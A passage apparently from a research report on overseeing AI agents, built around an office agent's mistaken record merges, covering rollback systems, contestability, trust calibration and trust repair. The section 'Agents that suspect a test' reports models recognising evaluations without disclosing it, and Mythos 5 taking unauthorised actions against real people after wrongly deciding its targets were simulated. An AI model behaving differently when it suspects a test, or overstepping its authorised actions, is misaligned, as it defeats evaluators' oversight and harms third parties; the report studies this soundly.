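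The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes would have been easier to spot than in a real project. There is stronger evidence that YoloFS doesn't interfere with routine work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded on 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of questions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task with YoloFS.

YoloFS covers only files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to messages and other outgoing actions, which wait in an outbox while the agent's local changes stay in a shadow copy. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the steps together, so it can catch a message that leaks a password the agent read earlier in a log. In 45 risky workflows assembled for the test, Cordon caught every violation before it took effect, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences.

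### When nothing can be reversed

A compensating action offsets an effect that nobody can undo directly, as a refund offsets a payment. The method comes from databases. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harm by agents, traces its recent use to the saga, a 1987 design by Garcia-Molina and Salem. In a saga, each step of a long task has a matching compensating action, and if the task fails, the system carries out those actions in reverse order.

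*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a hire car and then sends a confirmation email. If something goes wrong, the agent can cancel the bookings, perhaps for a fee, but it can't recall the email. The system described in the paper, also called Atomix, therefore lets reversible actions go ahead and holds irreversible ones until the rest of the work is complete.

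They compared this with other methods using 500 emails that should not have been sent, because the work behind them had failed, timed out or become outdated.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate after a failure | 400 |
| Return the agent to a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding emails until the work is complete | 0 |
| Atomix, with emails wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

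Every method delivered the 500 valid emails. Returning to a checkpoint failed because the agent could send the same email again on its second attempt. Two older methods that also hold emails did as well as Atomix, so the benefit comes from holding emails before they are sent, which an ordinary drafts folder also does.

Waiting helps only if something reveals the mistake in time. Atomix doesn't check whether an email is correct, so if the agent merged the father's and son's records without any technical error, Atomix would release the email that followed. It also can't guarantee that all the emails in a batch go out together. If the mail service failed after 10 of 40 emails, those 10 would already have reached customers.

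Choosing a compensating action takes judgement, because people disagree about what a good repair looks like. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans. People tended to prefer quick, closely targeted plans, even if they were less thorough. But two people judging the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scenarios were also invented, and a customer whose details had really leaked might care more about thoroughness than a stranger reading about it.

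Li and colleagues then trained a model on these preferences to choose among an agent's recovery plans, and tested it on 50 damaged computer set-ups. Human judges rated its repairs 120 Elo points above those of an unaided agent, which on the scale used in chess means winning about two comparisons in three. However, the method relies on something else to detect the harm first, and detection is the difficult part in the overnight job.

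### Can the people affected challenge an action?

The father who receives a puzzling email didn't delegate anything to the agent and can't see its log. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that someone in this position should be able to trace an action from the permission given for it to a challenge against it. They divided this path into seven stages and checked which ones a reader could reconstruct from 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers.

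| Stage | What a reader should be able to find out | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised the action, and within what limits | 17 | 38 |
| Action | What the agent changed, and with which tool | 40 | 15 |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoint | Where somebody could have stopped it beforehand | 6 | 40 |
| Validation | Who or what checked it, using separate evidence | 4 | 36 |
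| Recovery | What can be reversed or compensated for, and by whom | 2 | 38 |
| Contestation | How an affected person can challenge it and get a remedy | 1 | 28 |

Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, but a means of recovery was clearly visible in only 2. The one document with a clear way to challenge an action was a general work on designing AI that people can contest, and didn't describe a running agent. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that companies can make an agent highly observable without making anyone answerable for what it does. A detailed log may leave the user worse off, because they have to find and prove the mistake when it is too late to prevent it.

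These figures describe only what the documents disclose. Shi and DiFranzo stress that the systems may have unpublished safeguards, and a research paper about a new technique has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. One person did most of the classification, and no second person had completed a check of it. The standard was also strict, so retrying a failed task, for example, didn't count as recovery. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a larger survey of work on agents with lasting memory, also found that few researchers address the problem. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed included any way to roll back.

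Shi and DiFranzo want each consequential action to have an identifier that an affected person can quote in a complaint, and someone responsible for reviewing that complaint. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If the office manager's system stored each email with the number of the merge that led to it, she could quickly list every email that resulted from a wrong merge.

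### Repairing the overnight job

She has already stopped the agent and revoked its credential. She now switches off the automatic import of customers' replies and copies the logs and the live database. She confirms 120 merges in the database's log and finds 24 emails in the sent folder.

A script compares each merge with the backup and lists 15 in which the dates of birth differ or one is missing. She looks at the order histories and finds that 9 of these combined two people. The script can't detect other kinds of mistake, so she also needs to check the remaining 105. A random sample of 20 wouldn't be enough, because even if 13 of the 105 were wrong, it would miss all of them about 5% of the time. At half a minute each, she can read all 105 in under an hour. Suppose she finds no more errors. She then matches the 9 wrong merges against the sent folder and finds that 3 of them led to an email,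 each of which reached the wrong member of a family that shares an address.

| What needs attention | Can she restore it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 9 wrong merges | Yes | Copies the 18 original records from the backup |
| Orders added to those 9 records since the merge | Only if she can tell whose they are | Checks the payment name or asks the customer |
| 3 emails to the wrong person | No | Sends a correction |
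| Phone numbers from replies to those 3 emails | Yes, the old numbers are in the backup | Puts the old numbers back and asks again |

The other 111 merges and 21 emails need no repair, and she leaves them alone.

She writes the three corrections herself, since a second mistake would reach the same people. Each one explains that the company confused two customers with the same name, tells the recipient to ignore the first email, and gives a reference number and a contact name. The corrections shouldn't repeat anything from the other customer's record.

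The harm was small because the emails used fixed text. If the emails had included customers' details, the company could have asked the three recipients to delete them, but it couldn't have checked whether they did.

Finally, a colleague who didn't take part in the repair opens the 9 separated pairs and checks them against the backup. Apart from any new customers, the database should contain 111 fewer records than it did at 11 pm, and every overnight order should still be there. The sent folder should show each correction exactly once. The office manager should keep her copies of the logs for some months, because a wrong phone number may go unnoticed until a delivery driver tries to call it.

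## Measuring whether trust matches reliability

The agent made 120 of the 200 merges before the office manager stopped it, and it got 111 of those right, or 92.5%. She trusted it too much with merging if she had expected 99%, and too little if she had expected 80%. To find out which, somebody has to measure her trust as well as the agent's reliability, and trust is harder to measure.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

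Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), the standard review of the subject, defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. Trust can also be more or less specific. A person may trust an agent in general, or trust it to merge records but not to write to customers.

Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) summarizes as people relying on automation when it is capable and not when it isn't. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) had already named the two ways to miss that aim. Misuse is relying on automation too much, whatever the person's intentions, and disuse is relying on it too little. The office manager would misuse the agent by sending a faulty draft,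 and disuse it by redoing merges it had done correctly.

Miscalibrated trust often leads people to misuse or disuse an agent, but they can do either even when their trust matches its reliability, since they sometimes rely on an agent they doubt.

### Four kinds of measurement

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with "I trust the system", or an estimate of the chance that its next answer will be right | What the person actually does |
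| Choice to delegate | Whether the person does a task or leaves it to the AI | Reasons other than trust, such as a lack of time |
| Checking | How often the person looks at the evidence, tests a result or edits it | Whether the checking finds any mistakes |
| Acceptance | How many right and how many wrong results the person accepts | Why the person accepted them |

These measures can give conflicting results for the same person and the same night's work. Suppose the office manager rates the agent 3 out of 5, delegates the whole job because she is tired, then opens all 40 drafts in the morning and approves every one, including three faulty ones. Her questionnaire rating suggests moderate trust, her delegation suggests that she trusts the agent with the whole job, and her checking suggests that she is careful, but her approvals show that she missed every error.

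Ratings can also reflect something besides reliability. The students who tried OpenClaw trusted it least to send an email, perhaps because they couldn't unsend it. Acceptance is the most informative of the four measures, but only if somebody knows which results were right. The code reviewers approved more and more of the agents' work, but nobody knew which of it was right, so their approvals couldn't show whether they had become careless.

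### High acceptance, few errors caught

Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 90 are right, and a user reviews them all.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| User rejects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The user catches only 2 of the agent's 10 errors. Comparing her acceptance rate of 96% with the agent's reliability of 90% hides this, because it suggests that she trusts the agent only slightly too much. Accepting the 8 other wrong results is misuse, and rejecting 2 right ones is disuse.

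A person's level of trust is therefore different from her ability to tell good work from bad. A simple measure of that ability is the share of right results she accepts minus the share of wrong results she accepts. Here the difference is 98% minus 80%, or 18 points. A perfect reviewer would score 100, and someone who ignored the content would score 0 on average.

A reviewer's acceptance rate can exactly match the agent's reliability even if she reads none of its results. Suppose the agent gets 90 of 100 results right and she rejects every tenth one unseen. She will accept about 81 right results and 9 wrong ones, so her acceptance rate is 90%, but she catches only about one of the ten errors.

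The user in the table makes 90 correct decisions by accepting 88 right results and rejecting 2 wrong ones. She would also have made 90 if she had accepted everything unread. Her review is still useful if accepting a wrong result does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does ten times as much, her review cuts the total harm from 100 units to 82.

Her catch rate is hard to measure precisely because a reliable agent makes few errors for her to catch. If she catches 2 errors out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. As the agent improves, it takes longer to find out whether anyone would notice its mistakes.

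### Planning and executing with an agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent's plan better when they work on it themselves. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, and others had to accept it. In each group, only some could correct the agent's actions one by one. Three of the six original plans were correct and three were flawed.

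Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, trust was calibrated 75% to 97% of the time when the plan was correct, but only 3% to 27% of the time when it was flawed.

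Most people trusted the plans they saw, whether or not the plans were correct. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, the published figures work out to about 87% trust in the correct plans and about the same in the flawed ones. These participants would score roughly zero on the measure used for the acceptance table.

Letting people edit the plan or control the agent's actions didn't improve calibration on any task. The reason, He and colleagues think, is that the plans were well organised and sounded plausible. Editing could also lower the success rate. In the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when nobody could intervene and 75% when people could edit only the plan. Correcting individual actions helped more in the trip task, raising success from 6% to 23%, because the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

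A weakness of the scoring is that it compares trust in a plan with the plan's quality rather than with the outcome. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the fully automatic agent still got the right outcome 78% of the time, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The trip plan counted as correct, so the 81% of the fully automatic group who trusted it were scored as well calibrated, even though the agent then failed 94% of the time.

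The currency task doesn't have this problem. Its plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent missed one of them every time unless somebody changed the plan. In the fully automatic group, 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution after seeing it. This result comes from one task, and about half of the group still missed the error, but it supports the office manager's decision to read the finished emails instead of relying on the plan she approved at 11 pm.

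GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about people may still hold, since newer models probably write plans that are at least as convincing. The participants also had little at stake, as each good plan or correct result earned them only a five-pence bonus.

### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Someone who has watched an agent merge records well for months may expect it to write good emails too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this effect in 240 US adults. Participants did ten rounds each of three tasks, in random order. An AI assistant with scripted answers was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the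 AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. If a run of good merges raised the office manager's estimate from 75% to 95%, her estimate for emails might rise by 6 to 8 points, although success at matching phone numbers is weak evidence of skill at writing to customers.

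Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Participants believed that they were using the same system throughout, so they could reasonably take its performance on one task as evidence of its general quality. Only the researchers knew that it wasn't evidence of this. Still, a reasonable guess can be badly wrong, and participants were slow to correct theirs.

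The researchers compared each change in a person's estimate with the change that probability theory recommends:

*change* = (*outcome* − *current estimate*) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the number of answers the person has seen in this task. The starting belief carries the weight of *n*₀ earlier answers. To estimate *n*₀, the researchers asked participants beforehand how a right or a wrong answer would change their beliefs. If somebody starts at 50%, with *n*₀ equal to 10, and sees one right answer, their estimate should rise by 0.5/11, or about 4.5 points. Participants changed their estimates by only about half the amount the formula gives, which in this example would be a rise of 2.4 points.

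They learned this slowly even though the correct answer appeared after every round. The office manager doesn't get that feedback, so she counts any wrong merge she never discovers as a success.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether people delegated. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were more confident in themselves delegated less. People's initial estimates of the AI's accuracy, made before they had seen it do anything in that task, were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation. A trust questionnaire therefore partly measures a person's general attitude to automation, as well as their view of the agent.

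### Recording delegation instead of asking about trust

Chiatti and colleagues looked at how well trust ratings match people's intentions. They showed 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each one, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar task in future.

| Choice for a similar task | Low or middling trust (0 to 2) | High trust (3 or 4) | Total |
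|---|---|---|---|
| Do without the AI | 88 | 26 | 114 |
| Use the AI and check its work | 84 | 146 | 230 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 45 | 48 |

Even when trust was high, students chose to keep some control 79% of the time. But when a student's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Willingness to delegate also rose over the session, while trust showed no such trend. The students may have grown used to the AI or become tired.

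These were only intentions, and nobody handed over any work. People who say they would check an answer may not when they are busy. Most of the students were computer scientists, who may be warier of AI than other people, or more comfortable with it.

Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording what people do while they work with an AI. Each record, which they call an enacted delegation trace, would cover three things:

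- **Scope:** how much of the task the person hands over, and how central that part is
- **Oversight:** what the person inspects, tests or revises afterwards
- **Recovery:** whether the person notices a problem and takes back control.

For the overnight job, the trace might show that the office manager delegated 200 merges and 40 emails, compared 12 of the finished merges with the original records, and paused the agent at 3.48 am, after 120 merges. Chiatti and colleagues want researchers to consider delegation, checking and interruption together, because delegating a lot and stepping in promptly may be better oversight than delegating a little and never looking.

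The system hasn't been built or tested yet. A log can show that somebody opened a draft, but not that they read it. An edit doesn't prove good judgement either, since participants in the plan-then-execute study made some correct plans worse. To measure calibration from these traces, researchers would still need to know which results were right.

### Agents that suspect a test

Matching trust to an agent's record makes sense only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking, which may not be true of an agent that can recognise a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real-use prompts using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

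Newer models often raise the possibility themselves that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an alignment evaluation to test whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as its developers intended. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The test therefore provides very little evidence of how the model behaves when it has no such suspicion.

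Like the acceptance rate in the table, the 96% is only one side of a comparison, because it leaves out how often the model suspects a test during real work. It doesn't show that the model can tell the two apart, that it was sure, or that its suspicion made it behave better. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real jobs, its behaviour in tests might be a good guide to its behaviour at work. The danger is a model that suspects a test much more often during tests than during real jobs, and acts differently as a result.

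*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its models suspect a test but hardly estimating how this changes their behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and judged that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. These figures suggest that awareness has some effect, but they don't show whether it made the choices better or worse.

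A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its own assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

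Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave well. In one of AISI's cybersecurity exercises, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

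Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence against a model even if it thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in a model's favour if it suspected a test, because the suspicion may be the reason it behaved well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

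The office manager has no practical way to find out what her agent suspects, but she can wait until jobs have finished and then pick some at random to check. The agent can't have behaved differently on those jobs in particular, because nobody had picked them yet when it did the work. The sample is good evidence about her ordinary jobs if her checks would reveal a fault. It is much weaker evidence about a new kind of job, or about what the agent would do if she stopped checking altogether and it could tell.

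### What helps people tell good work from bad

**Visible uncertainty.** An agent can mark the results it is least sure of. Suppose the agent in the acceptance table marks 20 of its 100 results as doubtful, and these include 7 of the 10 errors. A user who checks only those 20 could catch 7 errors, compared with about 2 if the marks were random. The benefit depends on whether the agent marks the results that are wrong. In the overnight job, the agent had no reason to mark the father and son as doubtful, because they passed the matching rule.

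The evidence from experiments is mixed. A paper by He and colleagues cites an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues that varied the confidence an AI displayed. The study concluded that calibrating people's trust isn't enough to improve their decisions, and that they also need to know something the AI doesn't. Biswas and colleagues recommend showing uncertainty and a running score, such as eight out of ten answers verified, but didn't test either.

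More detail can also make people more willing to delegate without improving their judgment. In Chiatti and colleagues' study, students who saw an editable diagram of what the AI had understood from the video were more willing to delegate, but their delegation didn't match their trust any better. The groups were small, so this result is tentative.

**Checks with known answers.** A colleague could add wrong drafts to the office manager's pile, keep a list of them and remove them before anything goes out. At five a week, the manager would see 20 in four weeks, far more errors than a good agent would produce on its own. If she caught 16, her true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 94%.

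Planting errors is a good way to measure the office manager's attention, and Anthropic used a similar method when it put dangerous commands in front of its testers. Whether planting errors improves anyone's attention is less clear. Biswas and colleagues' participants did learn from seeing the right answers, but slowly. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the colleague plants only misspelt names, the office manager may become very good at spotting them and still miss the father and son.

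**Making people think first.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", or designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. One version asked people for their own decision before showing them the AI's, and another made them wait for the advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company choosing software by customer satisfaction might well remove them.

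Those participants were getting advice on single decisions, whereas an agent's work is longer and harder to judge. The plan-then-execute study also suggests that involving people isn't enough by itself. Its participants saw the agent's plan before forming their own view, and most of them trusted the plan.

The office manager could reverse that order for her 40 emails. For each customer, she would first see the two original records without the agent's decision and say whether they belong to the same person. She would then see the draft. At half a minute each, this would add 20 minutes to her morning, but she would judge the father and son before the agent's answer could influence her.

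## Restoring trust after a failure

After nine wrong merges and three misdirected emails, the office manager has to decide whether to let the agent work overnight again. Her readiness to trust it is separate from whether its record justifies giving it authority. A polite explanation might restore her confidence without making the next merge any safer, and one bad night might put her off an agent that makes fewer mistakes than she does.

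### Giving up on a system after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that it gets stronger after people see the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people and a statistical model used application data to predict how well real business students had done. Participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.

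Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied what people saw, including one where the alternative was a stranger's predictions. Yet the model was more accurate throughout. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task, and 90% to 97% larger on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. People who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better.

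Some loss of confidence was reasonable. In a study of 1,036 people, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen the model's results expected about 15, which was still far too many. Their mistake was switching to a worse forecaster. The office manager could make the same mistake by going back to merging records by hand without asking how often she would confuse a father and son herself.

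People are more forgiving if they have some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) gave 288 people the same choice, this time with a model that predicted students' test scores. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study, 68% chose the model when they could move its predictions by only 2 points, compared with 47% when they couldn't move them at all.

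In their last experiment, 818 people used the model for ten predictions, some with the power to adjust them and some without, and then learned how far off the predictions had been. Only people who couldn't make adjustments became less satisfied and less confident, although their predictions were, if anything, more accurate. For the next round, 12% of them chose to rely on the model alone, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust its predictions.

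The office manager may therefore feel better about the agent if she can edit its drafts, even if her edits don't remove any errors. Unlike with these models, she can also give the agent new instructions after a mistake, as long as every later session receives them.

### How trust builds up and runs down

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, offer a model of trust over months or years. Its central idea is relationship equity, a running total of the good and bad experiences that two partners have had with each other. A large positive balance can absorb a failure, whereas the same failure may do serious damage to a relationship with a low balance. The idea draws on research into married couples.

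In the model, each partner predicts how trustworthy the other is, decides how much to rely on them, and adjusts the prediction after seeing what they do. Partners with a low balance use formal agreements about who may do what and who checks it. As the balance grows, they rely more on informal cooperation.

The robot can also try to correct a person's trust, in either direction. To do this, it has to predict when its behaviour will fall short of what the person expects:

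| | The robot falls short | The robot does not fall short |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot expected to** | It has already warned the person, and can refer back to the warning | The warning was unnecessary, and repeated warnings may reduce trust |
| **The robot did not expect to** | It has to repair trust afterwards, for example by apologising or explaining | It doesn't need to do anything |

de Visser and colleagues call a warning of this kind trust dampening. They suspect that unexpected failures are the most common case in practice, and the father and son fit that description, since the agent had no idea that anything was wrong.

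The model is a theory, and its predictions are propositions for others to test. How to measure trust is also left open. Even if goodwill works this way, it is a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do. After a hundred pleasant mornings with the agent, the office manager should be just as careful as before about an email that discloses a customer's details.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

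Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, at the University of Michigan, have run several experiments on how robots can repair trust. In one, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to improve. After three mistakes, none of the four strategies fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*, 2023).

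*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 400 people in a simulated warehouse. A robot picked ten boxes and the participant checked each serial number. In four groups, the robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. Depending on the group, it then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. In a fifth group, it made no mistakes. How well apologies and denials worked depended partly on how much of a mind people thought the robot had.

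It isn't clear that trust should have recovered in that warehouse. The robot was wrong three times out of ten and didn't improve, so participants who stayed wary had good reason.

Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared a repair strategy with doing nothing. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small, and Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

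A good explanation can do better in some circumstances. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was helping somebody else leave the building. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others saw the reason. The robot became available again 30 seconds later. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at several points:

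| Moment | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial fall in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. On a longer questionnaire, however, average trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, 6.4 points without the reason and 5.8 with it. With only 19 people in each group, the benefit is uncertain. The robot also had a good reason for refusing and hadn't made a mistake, so players who learned the reason were right to forgive it. The office manager's agent has no such excuse for the nine wrong merges, although they did satisfy her matching rule.

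How well an explanation restores trust depends on the kind of failure. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports that explaining a failure as an error restored people's belief in a partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining it as a deliberate choice restored only belief in ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied robots that recognise their own failures. Each of 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm, which failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards, the robot did one of three things:

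- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It apologised, saying that something might have gone wrong, and left any repair to the person.
- It named the failure, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected the problem.

People gave higher ratings to robots that acknowledged a failure, even vaguely, than to those that ignored it. Trust also fell less after the same failure happened three times than after three different failures, perhaps because a person can work around one known weakness, while different failures suggest that more are coming. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite a finding by Nesset and colleagues that promising to improve and then failing again damages trust more than saying nothing.

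In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot had made a biased suggestion, invented a reference or got a fact wrong. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. A rote apology only said sorry, an explanatory one gave the cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on the user. People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after the biased suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented reference. In every conversation, the user had already spotted the mistake and the chatbot then corrected it. The study measured which apology people preferred, not whether they would trust the chatbot with another task.

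### From robots to unwatched agents

As in these experiments, trust in agents probably falls sharply after a failure, and an explanation probably helps somewhat. The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over, because most of the sessions were short, with little at stake, and people rated their trust instead of deciding what access to give.

The bigger difference is that participants usually saw the failure happen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an unwatched agent can go through many steps without revealing a mistake. The office manager might learn of a wrong merge from an angry customer three weeks later, and would then have to ask how many of the nights she had thought were free of errors really were. Someone who watches a robot drop a puzzle piece doesn't have to ask that about the previous five puzzles.

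Some direct evidence about agents comes from *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions that can act on their computers. One participant's agent changed some files and broke its own messaging connection, so the participant made its access read-only. Another, after putting up with repeated problems, said "I no longer had that patience". Some people keep using the agent but stop trusting it to work alone. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who watched most of an agent's actions because it strayed so often, and found that the job took several times longer than doing it by hand.

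These are individual accounts, so they can't show how most people respond or which repair works best. They do suggest that changing an agent's permissions may matter more than finding the right words.

### When an apology works too well

Researchers usually count a repair as successful if trust goes up. But if the agent is no more reliable than before, more trust may only make the next failure worse. Some repair methods listed in de Visser and colleagues' paper might restore trust in an agent that deserves less of it, such as denying fault, blaming somebody else and "gas-lighting", which means insisting that no error occurred.

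The puzzle experiment shows how easily this could happen. A robot that offered a vague apology and corrected nothing still got better ratings than one that ignored its failure. Admitting a possible problem is useful because it prompts the person to check, but it doesn't make the robot more likely to place the next piece correctly.

Language models produce fluent apologies easily, so an agent's apology is weak evidence of what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied apologies and compensation between language-model agents and found that an appropriate apology was a poor guide to whether the agent would cooperate afterwards.

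*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to repair trust after a robot failed repeatedly. With an office agent, though, the company would pay the compensation. That may be right for the customers, but it isn't a reason to expect better merges from the agent.

An explanation is more useful than an apology if someone can check it. Suppose the agent reports that it merged the father's and son's records because they share an email address and a landline. The office manager can look at both records, confirm this and search for other families who share both. She should treat the explanation as a lead and base her decision about access on what she finds.

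### How much a clean record shows

She also shouldn't rely on her memory of how well the agent has done. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users often didn't recall the variety of failures they had seen until they read specific examples. A written record is a better starting point, with each night's work checked and marked as clean or failed.

Suppose that an agent has worked for 100 nights without a failure. To estimate how often it will fail in future, she needs an assumption about its failure rate before the first night. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* nights with *f* failures, the expected failure rate is then:

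*expected rate* = (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 100 clean nights, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. If the agent fails on the next night, it rises to 2/103, almost twice as high. To get back to 1/102 with one failure on the record, she needs 202 nights in total (2/204), which means 101 more clean nights.

The same assumption gives the probability that the true rate is below 1%:

| Record | Expected failure rate | Probability that the true rate is below 1% |
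|---|---|---|
| 100 clean nights | 0.98% | 64% |
| A failure on night 101 | 1.94% | 27% |
| 101 more clean nights | 0.98% | 60% |

Other starting assumptions change the numbers but not the general pattern. Under one common alternative, which puts more weight on very low and very high rates, the estimate almost triples after the failure.

In an experiment by Alhaji and colleagues, cited by Webb and colleagues, people's trust rose gradually while a robot worked well and fell by more after each mistake. When failures are rare, one failure carries much more information than one success, so the sharp fall in trust and slow recovery seen in algorithm aversion can both be reasonable.

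Without assuming a starting rate, she can calculate how many clean runs it would take to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^*n* chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure. That chance drops below 5% at 299 runs, so about 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If one run fails, she needs 473 runs in total.

At five nights a week, 300 nights would take more than a year. She could count merges instead, since the agent makes 200 in a full night, but the calculation assumes that each merge is an independent test. The nine wrong merges weren't independent, because they all came from the same gap in her matching rule. An agent that misreads a rule can repeat the mistake 200 times in one night, so 300 merges from different lists over several nights are better evidence than 300 from two nights.

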